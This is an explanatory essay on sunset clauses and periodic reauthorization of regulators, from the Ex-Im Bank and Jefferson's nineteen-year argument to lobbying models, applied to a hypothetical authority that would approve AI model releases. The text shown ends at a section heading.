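# Sunset clauses and periodic reauthorization of regulators, and what they would do to an AI approval authority

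## What expires under a sunset clause and who must renew it

A sunset clause ends an agency, power, rule or funding authority on a set date unless it is renewed. Most statutes stay in force until a legislature repeals them, but an agency or power with a sunset clause ends if the legislature does nothing. Governments have attached sunset clauses to licensing boards, surveillance powers, tax cuts and export credit, and some recent laws and bills on artificial intelligence also include them.

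The Export-Import Bank of the United States, a federal agency that supports American exports with loans, guarantees and insurance, has a sunset clause in its charter. *Ex-Im Bank's General Statutory Authority Expires*, by the Congressional Research Service, explains that if the date passes without a new law, the bank cannot approve new loans, guarantees or insurance but can still service existing commitments, including payments on loans it approved earlier. It also continues to exist as a corporation for an "orderly liquidation". The bank faces such a date this month, and Fitzgerald (2026), in *US Exim Bank faces December renewal deadline*, reported that legislators must decide whether to extend its remit or close it down.

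A lapse is the expiry of a power or agency because no renewal passed in time, and the fallback is the legal situation that follows. The bank's fallback is a gradual winding-up. Other sunset clauses have very different fallbacks, and much of the argument about forced renewal depends on which one applies.

### What can expire

*Federal Sunset Proposals* (McMurtry, 2002), a history of the sunset idea prepared for Congress, lists three things that a legislature can set to expire: an agency's budget authority, the statute that founded the agency, and the rules the agency has issued. Legislatures also set expiry dates for particular powers, and officials issue individual orders that expire.

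If an agency's founding statute expires, the agency does too, as happens under Colorado law. *Sunset Review*, a guide on the Colorado legislation blog LegiSource, explains that the regulatory boards and divisions in one state department all have scheduled repeal dates, after which a board ceases operating. The effect on the people it regulated depends on the rest of the law. If the duty to hold a licence expires with the board, anyone may practise the trade, but if the duty survives, nobody can issue a new licence.

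A narrower clause ends one power and leaves the agency standing. Congress set several surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 to expire at the end of 2005, but set no expiry date for the Federal Bureau of Investigation, which used them. When a power like this expires, the older law applies again. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) gives the tax cuts of George W. Bush's first term as another federal case. If Congress had passed nothing by the end of 2010, the earlier, higher rates would have returned. There can be few legislators who want the older law back, which is often why they act.

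Funding is more complicated because Congress handles it in two steps. One law authorizes an agency's activities and the funding for them, and a second law, the appropriation, provides the money. An agency may not spend once its appropriation runs out, but often nothing happens when only the authorization expires. House and Senate rules call for an authorization before an appropriation, but Congress frequently sets those rules aside. The Congressional Budget Office linked more than $516 billion of spending in fiscal year 2024 to expired authorizations. An expired authorization is therefore a weak threat to an agency that Congress keeps funding. The exception is the authority to collect user fees, which regulated firms pay to fund their regulator's work, because that income stops if the authority lapses.

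Individual rules can expire while the agency and its statute remain. The notes to the Council of State Governments' *Summary of Sunset Legislation*, a 2023 survey, describe a state in which a regulation ends seven years after its last substantive review unless the agency takes the required action. If the rule lapses, the agency can fill the gap by issuing it again. In the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, economist Ryan Quandt treats rule expiration as a separate policy tool, because a review of agencies can leave accumulated old rules untouched. He counts only four states that adopted it.

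The last thing that can expire is a single order, which binds a particular firm or covers a particular product. Under the Controlled Substances Act, the US attorney general can issue a temporary order placing a new drug under the strictest controls. The order ends after two years but can be extended for one more while the government works on a permanent listing. If the government does not finish in time, the temporary control ends, but the attorney general keeps the power to issue such orders. A time-limited approval is also an order, but its expiry imposes a restriction instead of lifting one, because the product must come off the market until the regulator grants a new approval.

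### Who renews, and on what terms

To continue an expiring agency or power, with or without changes, a legislature must normally pass a new law, called a reauthorization. A US federal reauthorization needs a majority in each chamber and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. In practice, it also needs a committee willing to move it and leaders willing to schedule it. Anyone in this process who can stop the bill by refusing is a pivotal blocker.

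Other arrangements need fewer people to agree. Under the National Emergencies Act, a national emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice continuing it, so one official can renew it year after year. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which McMurtry considers perhaps the first federal example of the sunset idea, ends each advisory committee after two years unless a statute sets another term or the government formally renews it. In the state the Council of State Governments describes, the agency that wrote a rule also renews it.

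Under tacit extension, a power continues past its expiry date without any action. European Union statutes that delegate rule-making to the European Commission often do so for five years, then extend the delegation for equal periods unless the European Parliament or the Council objects in time. Opponents must therefore assemble a majority to end the power, whereas an ordinary sunset clause requires supporters to assemble one to renew it.

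Renewals also differ in content. A clean extension changes only the expiry date. Baugus and Bose list it as one of four possible outcomes, alongside renewal with changes, consolidation with another body, and termination. Renewal with changes can alter an agency's duties, the make-up of its board or its funding. Many states prepare for the choice with a sunset review, which formally evaluates the agency before its expiry date and makes recommendations to the legislature. Texas's Sunset Advisory Commission explained in its *Summary of the Final Report* (1983) that such a review is tied to a deadline because, as is generally agreed, legislatures do not examine programs systematically unless something forces them to.

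A clean extension is easier to pass because legislators don't have to agree on new text, but it gives up the scrutiny that was supposed to justify the deadline. A renewal with changes lets the legislature fix problems the review found. It also gives everyone with an interest in the agency's statute, including the firms it regulates, a chance to seek amendments.

### From Jefferson's nineteen years to the state sunset laws

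The argument for expiry is older than any of these statutes. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 6, 1789, Jefferson began from the principle that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but may not bind the next. Using a mortality table by the French naturalist Buffon, he calculated that half of all people aged 21 or more at a given moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. He concluded that no majority could validly contract a debt for longer than that and, by the same reasoning, that constitutions and ordinary laws naturally expired after 19 years.

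Jefferson argued that a later generation's power to repeal laws is no substitute for having them expire. Repeal would be equivalent, he wrote, only if the will of the majority could always prevail "fairly and without impediment". He thought it could not, because factions take hold of public councils, bribery corrupts them, and representatives follow personal interests. A law of limited duration was therefore "much more manageable than one which needs a repeal". This is still the core of the case for sunset clauses. Those who benefit from a bad law can block its repeal, but that does not keep the law in force past its expiry date.

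In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison replied on February 4, 1790 that the obstacles that make it hard to repeal a bad law also make it hard to renew a good one. He expected "violent struggles" between those who wanted to restore the old law and those who wanted to remodel it, a fall in property values as each deadline approached, and an advantage for the shrewder and more enterprising part of society. He also feared an interregnum, a period with no valid government. His remedy was tacit assent, under which a law stands as long as nobody explicitly dissents.

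Madison was answering a proposal to end every law at once, including property law, so his most serious warnings apply much less to a clause that covers one agency. He conceded that the principle could be useful "in some particular cases". But his point about obstacles still applies, because a renewal bill for a single agency has to pass through the same committees and chambers as any other bill.

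The Sedition Act of 1798 had an end date and expired with John Adams's presidency, but Baugus and Bose do not count it as a modern sunset law because nobody meant to renew it. The idea of putting end dates on regulators came later. William O. Douglas, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in the 1930s before he joined the Supreme Court, proposed to President Franklin Roosevelt that the government abolish every agency within ten years of its creation, because industries would otherwise capture their regulators. By Douglas's account, which McMurtry quotes, Roosevelt "would always roar with delight at that" but never acted on it.

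The political scientist Theodore Lowi gave the idea its theoretical basis in *The End of Liberalism* (1969, reissued in 2009). He argued that the American state had grown by handing broad powers to agencies, which became captives of the interest groups they dealt with. He proposed a "tenure of statutes" act, under which an agency's founding law would come up for expiry after about ten years. Lowi wanted better law rather than a smaller government, as he explained four decades later in a letter, *Lowi's Intent and the Origin of Sunset*. He expected the approaching expiry to force a revision, and ten years of practice to show the drafters what to clarify. He also complained in the letter that Common Cause, a citizens' reform group, had taken over the proposal, renamed it "sunset" and turned it towards efficiency and short life.

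Colorado enacted the first state sunset law in 1976, after the state chapter of Common Cause took up the idea out of frustration with its attempts to reform Colorado's regulatory boards. The same year, John Gardner, the group's founding chairman, gave a US Senate subcommittee ten principles for a workable law. *The Status of Sunset in the States* (Stephens, 1982) reprints them. Gardner proposed that agencies end on a fixed date, at intervals of perhaps six or eight years, and that legislators review agencies in the same policy field together, after competent preliminary studies. He also called for safeguards against arbitrary termination. A federal bill to make lawmakers review most federal programs at least every ten years passed the Senate 87 to 1 in 1978 but never became law.

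The states moved faster, but many later abandoned their sunset laws or stopped using them. Stephens, in a survey for Common Cause, counted 35 states with sunset laws in March 1982, and McMurtry gives 36 for the same year. By 1990, 12 of those 36 had stopped using the process. The reasons included the cost and time of reviews, disappointment that so few agencies closed, low public participation, and intensive lobbying by vested interests. For 2002, McMurtry found at least 18 states with active laws, at least 13 that had repealed or suspended theirs or let them go inactive, 13 that had never enacted one, and 6 that she could not classify, most of which had replaced the original law with some other form of review. So roughly half of the states that had adopted sunset laws still had one in the full sense a quarter of a century after Colorado's.

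Other counts differ because they are based on different definitions of a sunset law. Baugus and Bose, using 2010 data, report only five repeals and three states that never had a law, but they count states that merely attach expiry dates to selected bills as having one. Sources also conflict on individual states. McMurtry lists Mississippi among those that never enacted a law, whereas the Council of State Governments records that a Mississippi Sunset Act ended in 1984. In 2011, states moved in both directions. Florida eliminated its sunset statute, and Nevada, which had dropped an earlier law, set up a legislative subcommittee to review its boards at least once every ten years.

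### The question for an authority that approves AI models

Most of the agencies in those early state reviews licensed occupations. An approval authority instead regulates products, which may not be sold, released or used without its permission. The US Food and Drug Administration has this power over new medicines. An AI approval authority would decide whether a developer may release an advanced model.

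The effect of letting an AI approval authority expire would depend on whether the duty to seek approval expired with it. If it did, developers could release models without permission, and a developer that disliked the system would gain from a lapse. If the duty remained and only the authority's power to grant approvals expired, no one could lawfully release a new model, and that same developer would need the renewal more than anyone.

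Douglas and Lowi both wanted expiry dates to protect against regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees at the public's expense. The Texas commission reported in 1983 that licensing agencies often develop close ties with trade organizations and that boards drawn only from the regulated profession may neglect the wider public. A deadline gives outsiders a regular occasion to expose such ties. In Stephens's survey, 23 of the 35 states named greater efficiency and public accountability as a principal benefit of their sunset laws.

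The officials who gave those answers were responsible for the reviews and had some reason to think well of them, which makes their complaints more telling. A third said they heard only from licensed professionals on sunset matters, and they named pressure from professional associations as the main reason legislators rejected the reviewers' recommendations. If associations of local practitioners could sway legislators, large AI companies could presumably sway them at least as much. It is therefore unclear whether forced renewal would discipline an authority that approves AI models or expose it to industry lobbying at each deadline.

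## The case that forced renewal disciplines a regulator

*Delegation and Time* (Adler and Walker, 2020) argues for regular renewal of agencies' statutes because Congress can leave them unchanged for decades. When Congress delegates, it gives an agency the power to make binding rules. Critics of delegation usually object to how much power Congress hands over, but Adler and Walker, both law professors, object to how long agencies go on using it. A power granted decades ago may now serve purposes that the enacting Congress never foresaw and the present one would reject.

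### Inertia protects an agency from correction

When the Federal Communications Commission first adopted open internet rules in 2010, it relied on a 1934 statute that Congress had last substantially revised in 1996, before Wi-Fi networks existed. The Clean Water Act of 1972 concentrates on pollution from identifiable outlets such as pipes. Dispersed sources such as farm run-off now threaten water quality far more, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has little authority over them. Adler and Walker report that federal agencies issued 7,263 final rules in 2015 and 2016, while Congress enacted 329 laws. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, they noted that a rule issued in 2020 might rest on a 50-year-old statute.

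Congress has other ways to control an agency, such as cutting its funds or questioning its officials. Adler and Walker accept that these tools can restrain an agency but argue that they cannot update its powers. Around 2000, for example, Congress attached conditions to the EPA's budget that kept it from using the Clean Air Act against greenhouse gases. When Congress stopped renewing the conditions, the EPA was left with a law designed mainly for local air pollution and last amended in 1990.

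These agencies were stretching old powers or lacked the powers they needed, which is different from being captured. In their study of state sunset reviews, Baugus and Bose argue that interest groups with access to the executive branch can capture an agency and divert it from the mission the legislature gave it. Many state legislatures meet only part of the year and know less about the agency than the executive does, so they struggle to correct it. The captured agency is then protected by both its allies in the executive and the difficulty of passing any bill.

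But inertia also protects honest regulators. Adler and Walker describe how, in the early 1990s, reforms to federal environmental laws had support in both parties but were opposed by the House leadership and most large environmental groups. The existing laws would stay in force if the renewal bills failed, so Congress shelved the bills and the reforms with them. Inertia blocked a change that many legislators wanted, but it helped environmentalists who were defending strict laws. If those laws had really been about to expire, the EPA's critics would have had the leverage.

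### Expiry moves the burden of proof

Jefferson's worry that the beneficiaries of a bad law can block its repeal also came up in 1789, when the First Congress debated an end date for the Impost Act, a tax on imports. Some members thought the end date unnecessary because a later Congress could always repeal the tax. Elbridge Gerry replied that the president or a single house could block a repeal, according to *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007), a law review article on the history and theory of expiring statutes. James Madison had proposed the end date, and Congress adopted it less than a year before he warned Jefferson against letting all laws expire.

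Baugus and Bose see the same mechanism in state sunset reviews, which they regard mainly as a bargaining tool. A legislature that wants to change an agency must normally pass a bill, and the governor may veto it. If the agency is due to expire, the legislature can end it by doing nothing, which makes its threats credible and gives it a say in the agency's agenda. Baugus, Bose and Jacob explain in *Get in line* (2021) that the idea draws on the economist Roger Congleton's "king-and-council" model, in which a ruler and a council share control of policy.

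An invented example shows how much the end date can matter. Suppose oversight of an industry runs from 0 (none) to 10 (the strictest). The legislature wants 6. A captured agency operates at 3, and a group that can block new legislation, perhaps a committee friendly to the industry, also wants 3. Each side judges an outcome only by how far it is from the level it wants.

Under a permanent law, oversight stays at 3 if no bill passes. The committee prefers that level, so it refuses every offer. If the law expires instead, refusing to renew it leaves the industry with no oversight, or 0, which is 3 points from the committee's preferred level. The committee will then accept any level above 0 and below 6, because all of those are less than 3 points away. The legislature can offer 5.9 and get almost everything it wants.

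| Level the legislature offers | Distance from the committee's preferred 3 | Committee's answer under a permanent law | Committee's answer if the law expires and the fallback is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | Refuses | Accepts |
| 5 | 2 | Refuses | Accepts |
| 5.9 | 2.9 | Refuses | Accepts |
| 6 | 3 | Refuses | Has no preference |
| 7 | 4 | Refuses | Refuses |

The result depends on strong assumptions. The legislature makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the old law can't be extended unchanged. If it could, the committee could hold out for that and keep oversight at 3. The agency must also apply the level in the new law, which a captured agency might not do. The committee must believe that the legislature would let the law lapse, even though a lapse would leave the legislature 6 points from its goal and the committee only 3 from its own. Finally, the threat works only if the committee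 wants some oversight, since a committee that wanted none would welcome the lapse.

Supporters expect the prospect of renewal to improve an agency's conduct between deadlines too. Walt Lukken, a former member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US derivatives markets, wrote that an agency has to earn routine reauthorizations over time. Adler and Walker cite the commission as a case where periodic renewal of its funding authority encouraged better work. But that authority has lapsed at least five times in the commission's half-century, and the commission kept working each time.

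Even where the threat is real, it makes an agency answer to the legislature, which may not want stricter oversight. Baugus and Bose acknowledge that legislatures use sunset reviews partly to increase their own influence. In the example, a legislature that wanted oversight at 2 could use the same deadline to lower it. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review*, a comparison of the fifty US states, found that sunset provisions were the most effective way of reducing the overall amount of regulation. The states may have dropped useless rules or useful ones, and the finding is not evidence that captured agencies became tougher.

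Adler and Walker reject the charge that forced renewal is biased against regulation, arguing that Congress often made environmental statutes stricter when it reauthorized them, including the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act. Renewal can work in either direction because a renewal bill moves policy towards whatever the current majority wants. It should make an agency stricter if the agency is more lenient than the majority, and more lenient if it is stricter.

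### A deadline secures legislative attention

Legislators have little time and rarely spend it on an agency that works tolerably well. The US Constitution forces them to revisit the army's funding by limiting army appropriations to two years. Alexander Hamilton argued in *Federalist* No. 26 that this limit would oblige Congress to deliberate regularly on whether to keep an army and to vote on the question in front of its constituents. Expiring laws still set much of Congress's agenda. Gersen cites research finding that they significantly constrained the agendas of about 56 percent of committee chairs in 1992. An aide to one House committee said of a law on nuclear accidents that was about to expire, "that's our agenda and it's big."

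A more recent case is the Farm Bill, which Congress renews every five or six years. Department of Agriculture officials told Walker in an earlier study that renewal had greatly strengthened their relationship with the committees that oversee them. Adler has also argued in a blog post that expiry may explain why recent Congresses have renewed farm programs and the Export-Import Bank while passing little other substantive legislation.

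Forced renewal disciplines a regulator only if a lapse has consequences. When the Clean Air Act's authorization ran out in 1998, the EPA carried on as before. Adler and Walker therefore recommend designing the consequences of a lapse to hurt groups on opposing political sides without causing a catastrophe. If the Clean Air Act lapsed under their scheme, existing rules would stay in force but the EPA could not issue new rules or permits. Companies need permits and environmental groups want new rules, so both would press Congress to act. Adler and Walker would set these terms separately for each statute, and they call a single expiry rule for every agency "bold, yet foolish".

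Committees must take the time for renewals from other work, which their members may consider more urgent, and congressional staff numbers have fallen in recent decades. Adler and Walker suggest spreading deadlines over several years, limiting debate and perhaps prohibiting amendments. Prohibiting amendments would save time but leave most members with only a yes-or-no vote on a committee's text. Pierce (2020), a law professor who shares their worries about old statutes, doubts that Congress can resume regular lawmaking without changes to how its members win election. Adler and Walker reply that they hope he is wrong.

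Legislators have a mixed record when programs come up for renewal. Congress kept extending a tax credit for hiring certain groups of workers despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring, but it let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992. In 2011 it extended expiring surveillance powers without changing them. Gersen concludes that Congress neither approves renewals automatically nor reliably uses what it has learned. A meaningful deadline therefore makes a vote likely, but whether anyone re-examines the agency first depends on the committee and the politics of the year.

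### A second decision can draw on better evidence

Gersen's main argument is that legislators facing a new danger have to act before anyone understands it well, so their first law may be wrong. A temporary law forces them to decide again, when they know at least as much as they did the first time. By then, fear after a dramatic event may also have faded. Lobbyists who know they must come back also have a reason to be truthful, because legislators can punish them at renewal for misleading claims. Venture capitalists similarly fund new companies in stages and keep the option of stopping. Gersen concludes that temporary laws should be the normal response to newly recognized risks. He sees much less benefit where legislators are likely to get policy right the first time, because renewal then adds work and gives opponents a chance to end a good law.

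He tested the theory on the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers began to exclude terrorism from their policies, and Congress agreed to cover part of any future losses for three years. The time limit allowed Congress to wait for better estimates of the risk before committing permanently. When the term ended, Congress renewed the program with higher thresholds for federal help and another end date, which is roughly what the theory predicts.

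The lobbyists did not behave as predicted, however. Industry representatives told Congress that terrorism was uniquely uninsurable and that private insurers could cover natural disasters. But insurers had asked for similar federal support against natural disasters in each of the three previous Congresses. The prospect of renewal had not made their testimony complete, which Gersen calls "something of an embarrassment for one portion of the theory".

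Kysar (2011), another law professor, rejects the broader claim, arguing that sunset provisions do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. In *Dynamic Legislation* (2019), she proposed laws that update themselves without further action by Congress. Such laws would avoid the danger of a lapse, but someone must decide in advance what the updates should follow. A tax threshold can follow inflation, but there is no agreed index of how dangerous an AI model is.

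AI fits Gersen's description of a new risk, and some writers on AI policy have taken up sunset clauses. Frazier's *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, an essay for the online Digest of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, recommends them as a way to stop outdated rules from becoming permanent. He gives the example of a US rule that requires truck drivers to place warning triangles near a stopped vehicle, which makes little sense for a truck without a driver. He argues that legislators should set an evaluation period, choose the criteria in advance and decide what vote an extension would need, and that university law centres could carry out the evaluations. Frazier is concerned with rules that slow progress after their purpose has gone and does not discuss regulators that have become too lenient, so his version of discipline would mostly make AI regulation lighter.

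Frazier admits that sunset clauses have often fallen short in practice. An evaluation may leave out critical information, and a vague clause leaves companies unsure whether the law will survive. He also proposes "sunrise clauses", under which a law takes effect only once the regulator has shown it can enforce the law. California's privacy agency, for example, fell behind its deadlines for writing rules. A new AI approval authority could fall behind too, and if its first term were short, reviewers would mostly judge how quickly it had hired people.

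If legislators will not accept a sunset clause, Frazier would settle for regular reviews with no expiry attached. The federal evidence he describes is mixed. Between 2001 and 2006, nine agencies reviewed more than 1,300 of their regulations and changed very little. By 2014, a study of hundreds of reviews at 22 agencies found that they had revised, clarified or removed text in 90 percent of cases. Reviews can evidently produce changes without a threat of expiry, but the results depended heavily on how seriously an administration took them. The agencies were also reviewing their own rules, so their record is weak evidence of whether legislators would revise a statute without being forced to.

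An expiry date can also distort the evidence about whether a law works. Gersen points out that if a temporary law demands costly changes, companies that expect it to end may do as little as possible. The law then looks less effective than a permanent version would have been, so legislators may drop it. An AI developer that expected an approval law to lapse in three years would have little reason to build an expensive testing program. Legislators can learn more from a temporary law when the important evidence doesn't depend on what companies do, as with ongoing scientific research.

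### Temporary powers are easier to enact

The last argument is that a sunset clause could make it easier to create a regulator at all. Legislators who would oppose a permanent agency may accept one that has to prove itself within a few years. *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) cites a study of the 2007–2008 Congress by Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel, which suggests that bills with sunset provisions are more likely to pass.

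Gersen's account of what a law is worth to an interest group helps to explain this. Suppose a law costs a company the same amount every year, and the company counts each year's cost at 90 percent of the year before. A permanent law is then equivalent to paying 10 years' costs today. A law that is certain to end after five years is equivalent to paying only about 4.1 years' costs, so the company should spend much less on fighting it. These figures are illustrative, and the difference shrinks if the company expects a renewal and disappears if renewal is certain.

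Making laws easier to pass helps bad laws as much as good ones. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after September 11, 2001, and the act's end dates arguably made that easier. Gersen replies that legislators can judge a temporary bill as well as a permanent one, but he accepts that they may give a bill less thought because it is temporary. Frazier adds that sponsors may win over opponents by promising a faithful review, and that political changes can then make the law permanent without that review.

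Supporters of an AI approval authority might have to accept an end date to get the authority through the legislature. But an end date lowers opposition only to the extent that opponents think the authority may really end. A developer that accepts a five-year law because it may lapse has good reason to save some of its lobbying for the fifth year.

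## The case that renewal deadlines give industry leverage

The developer would have few rivals in that fifth year, because hardly anyone else has as much at stake. Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that people who share an interest will not necessarily act together to pursue it. A favourable law benefits everyone in a group, including members who did nothing to get it. In a large group, one person's contribution makes no noticeable difference, so self-interested members leave the work to others even when they all agree on the goal. Large groups therefore organize only if something compels people to join or rewards them individually. The American Medical Association, for example, attracted doctors with its journals and its help in malpractice suits, and its political power was a by-product.

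A small group can avoid this problem because each member may gain enough to justify paying for lobbying. Olson thought this explained why 825 of the 1,247 organizations in a congressional index of lobbies from the late 1940s represented business. Most industries contain few firms, and 153 of the 421 trade associations in metal products had fewer than 20 members. A single large firm with its own stake, which Olson called a "group of one", is in an even better position because it can hire lobbyists without having to organize anyone.

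An authority that approves advanced AI models would regulate a handful of very large companies. It would protect many millions of people, few of whom would have reason to study a renewal bill. But Olson argued that the power of small groups is limited. An industry tends to win on matters that concern only itself, because it is often the only organized group involved. On questions that divide the whole country, it faces other large organizations. Olson's examples were welfare programs and progressive taxation, whose growth business had failed to stop. AI companies would therefore have the greatest advantage over the details of a renewal, such as which models need approval, and less advantage if the authority's survival became an election issue.

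### Why legislators may prefer deadlines

In Olson's theory, interest groups approach legislators. Fred McChesney's *Money for Nothing* (1997) added cases in which legislators act first, which he called rent extraction. Sidak's *The Petty Larceny of the Police Power* summarizes the central argument: officials threaten people's wealth, then collect part of it in return for leaving the rest alone. McCaffery and Cohen's *Shakedown at Gucci Gulch* (2006) compares ordinary lobbying to bribery and rent extraction to extortion, though the payments in question are legal campaign contributions. McChesney meant his theory to supplement the older one, according to a review published by the Independent Institute.

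Kysar applied this reasoning to expiring tax provisions in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006). Kysar's *Lasting Legislation* (2011) restates the argument, starting from the same point that Baugus and Bose make about state agencies. Legislators can end an expiring law by doing nothing, so the threat is credible, and companies will therefore pay more to avert expiry than a threatened repeal. Limits on campaign contributions give legislators another reason to like short-lived laws, because a donor can give only so much at one time and a series of renewals can bring in more than a single permanent law.

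Lobbyists benefit as well. One told the journal *Tax Notes* in 1995 that a temporary tax provision always supplies "someone who will help pay the mortgage". The lobbyist promises to fight for a permanent law, warns the client that even six months would be lucky, and then obtains a year, and the grateful client signs on again. A member of Congress, asked why such provisions were not permanent, replied, "Why, I'd lose all my friends!" When President Obama proposed making the research tax credit permanent after nearly three decades of renewals, Senate Republicans wrote to ask for an extension and improvement instead.

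These are anecdotes. Kysar also accepts that a company should value a short-lived benefit less than a lasting one. George Yin, another law professor, objected that legislators can also threaten permanent laws repeatedly, and can always find other laws to sell. Kysar answered that each legislator has only a few supporters able to pay large sums. In her analysis of 2008 data, senators received an average of about 17 donations of $5,000 or more from political action committees, which collect and distribute campaign money, and a median of five. The figures suggest that big donors are scarce, but they do not show that expiry dates raise more money from them.

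Companies pay for a tax credit's renewal because they want it to continue, but many would prefer a weaker regulator and might pay to change or defeat its renewal bill. Legislators would still have something to offer both sides, since the regulator's supporters would fear a lapse. Kysar noted that an approaching sunset date lets legislators raise money from a provision's opponents as well as its supporters.

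McCaffery and Cohen illustrate this with the federal estate tax, which falls on wealthy people's property when they die. Rich families wanted to abolish it, while insurers and tax advisers profited from helping clients avoid it. A 2001 law lowered the top rate in steps from 55 percent to 45 percent, abolished the tax for 2010 alone, and restored the 55 percent rate in 2011. A $10 million estate would owe roughly $3 million if its owner died in 2009, nothing in 2010, and about $5 million after that. Both sides had reason to keep lobbying until Congress settled the matter.

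The usual explanation is that Senate budget rules required 60 votes for a permanent repeal. McCaffery and Cohen doubt this, because more than 60 senators had voted for repeal at one time or another, although more than 40 had voted against it. In October 2002, when the 60-vote rule was about to end, the senators unanimously extended it. This fits the theory that they wanted to keep the issue alive, but it also fits ordinary caution about the budget. McCaffery and Cohen say they cannot quantify how much of politics their theory explains. Viswanathan (2007), in *Sunset Provisions in the Tax Code*, agrees that uncertainty about renewal helps legislators extract payments, but attributes the expiry dates to attempts to get around budget limits. Those limits would give legislators much less reason to put an end date on a regulator, because a regulator costs far less than a large tax cut.

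### Do lobbying and donations rise near a deadline?

The clearest recent figures concern the 2017 tax cuts, many of which were due to expire at the end of 2025. *Tax Lobbying Ramps Up in Q3 Ahead of Elections* (Reilly, 2024) reported that lobbying disclosures for the third quarter of 2024 mentioned the cuts 33 percent more often than in the second quarter and 67 percent more often than in the first. Lobbyists had been urging companies to start more than a year before the deadline. The figures count mentions rather than spending, and the approaching election may also have contributed to the rise.

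Tax extenders are a package of temporary tax breaks that Congress renewed repeatedly. *Corporate Lobbying on Tax Extenders and the GE Loophole*, by Americans for Tax Fairness, counts 1,359 lobbyists who worked on the package between January 2011 and September 2013, more than a tenth of all federal lobbyists registered in 2013. Their names appeared 12,378 times in quarterly reports, or about nine times each. The group campaigned against one of the largest of these tax breaks, and it did not compare the totals with lobbying on permanent tax breaks of similar value.

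Stratmann (1998), in *The Market for Congressional Votes*, used the timing of donations to test whether political action committees give only to help elect candidates they like or also to influence votes. If they cared only about elections, their donations should not follow the legislative calendar. He found that donations rose in the weeks around legislative events that mattered to the donors, as well as around elections.

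An earlier study bears more directly on renewal because it covers farm programs that Congress must regularly reconsider. Stratmann (1995), in *Campaign Contributions and Congressional Voting*, examined ten votes on farm price supports and quotas in 1981 and 1985, both years in which Congress passed a new farm bill. According to *Do Campaign Contributions from Farmers Influence Agricultural Policy*, the study found that money from farm political action committees had a stronger effect when given in the same election cycle as the vote than when given during the previous Congress. A donor who wants to influence a renewal therefore does better to give shortly before it. Callahan, in *The Impact of Agricultural Political Action Committee Donations on Repeated Farm Bill Votes*, says the farm bill's five-year cycle gives the farm lobby ample opportunity to do so.

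Together, these figures make it likely that renewals attract money and lobbyists. They do not show whether the expiry date itself causes this or whether any important vote would do the same. Finding out would take a comparison of similar laws with and without expiry dates. McCaffery and Cohen add that researchers have found it surprisingly hard to prove that donations change votes, partly because interest groups give to politicians who already agree with them.

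### When the pivotal blocker wants less oversight

Donations are only one source of this leverage. An industry needs majorities in both chambers and usually the president's signature to weaken a permanent regulator by statute, but it needs only one pivotal blocker willing to refuse renewal to threaten an expiring one.

In the earlier example, the agency operated at an oversight level of 3, the legislature wanted 6 and a lapse meant 0. A committee that wanted 3 had to accept almost 6.

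Suppose the committee wants 1 instead. A lapse would leave it 1 point from its goal, so it will refuse any renewal further away than that, meaning anything above 2, including a clean extension at 3. The legislature prefers even weak oversight to none, so it has to settle for just under 2. Under a permanent law, the committee could not have forced this cut, because the legislature would have refused to pass it and oversight would have stayed at 3. If the committee wants 0, it will accept no renewal and the power lapses.

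| Level the blocker wants | Renewals the blocker accepts | Result under a permanent law | Result if the law expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Below 6 | 3 | Just under 6 |
| 2 | Below 4 | 3 | Just under 4 |
| 1.5 | Below 3 | 3 | Just under 3 |
| 1 | Below 2 | 3 | Just under 2 |
| 0 | None | 3 | 0 |

If a lapse would reduce oversight to 0, the blocker accepts any level up to twice the one it wants. The clause therefore strengthens oversight if the blocker wants more than half the current level (1.5 here) and weakens it if the blocker wants less. This is because a lapse would hurt a blocker that wants a somewhat weak regulator, but would do little or no harm to one that wants a very weak regulator or none.

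The blocker can do even better if the example changes in either of two ways. First, the legislature may not know what the committee wants. A committee that wants 3 could then pretend to want 1.5, and the legislature would offer just under 3 when it could have obtained almost 6. Second, the committee may write the bill itself and leave the legislature to accept or reject it. The legislature prefers any oversight up to its goal of 6 to none, so a committee that wants 1 can propose 1 and get it.

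How much leverage a renewal deadline would give industry over an AI approval authority depends largely on what the largest developers want and how far whoever can block renewal agrees with them. Developers might value a modest federal regulator that reassures customers, just as drug makers have reason to want a working regulator when they cannot sell without its approval. A developer that expected the authority to refuse its next model might prefer to have no regulator. But a failure to renew the authority would leave developers unregulated only if the duty to seek approval lapsed too.

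### Working under an expiry date

An expiry date can also weaken an agency before anyone votes on renewal. Kysar argues that temporary laws disrupt planning by public as well as private bodies. An AI approval authority would have to compete with developers for staff, and it could not promise them a career beyond its expiry date. Some would probably leave as the date approached. Developers could often hire them at once, but the authority, if renewed, might need years to replace them.

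Companies can also wait for the deadline. A developer that receives a costly demand in the authority's last year has good reason to contest it, because the authority may close before the dispute ends or return with weaker powers. Gersen's warning that firms do as little as possible under a temporary law applies most strongly then. The developer risks little by delaying unless the renewed law preserves old cases and penalties.

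The agency's leaders know which committee will handle the renewal and which companies have its attention. Refusing a large developer's model a few months before the vote could endanger the renewal, so they may postpone the decision or approve the model with mild conditions. Supporters of sunset clauses welcome this pressure, saying that an agency should earn its renewal. But the agency has to satisfy whoever can block the bill, and that person may want something quite different from what the public or most legislators want. Texas's oil regulator, the Railroad Commission, has had to seek renewal several times while overseeing one of the state's most powerful industries.

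These effects follow from people's incentives, and their size would depend heavily on the length of the term. An authority up for renewal every ten years would spend much less of its time near a deadline than one up for renewal every three. Cautious legislators are also most likely to give a new regulator a short term.

### Permanent agencies have lobbyists too

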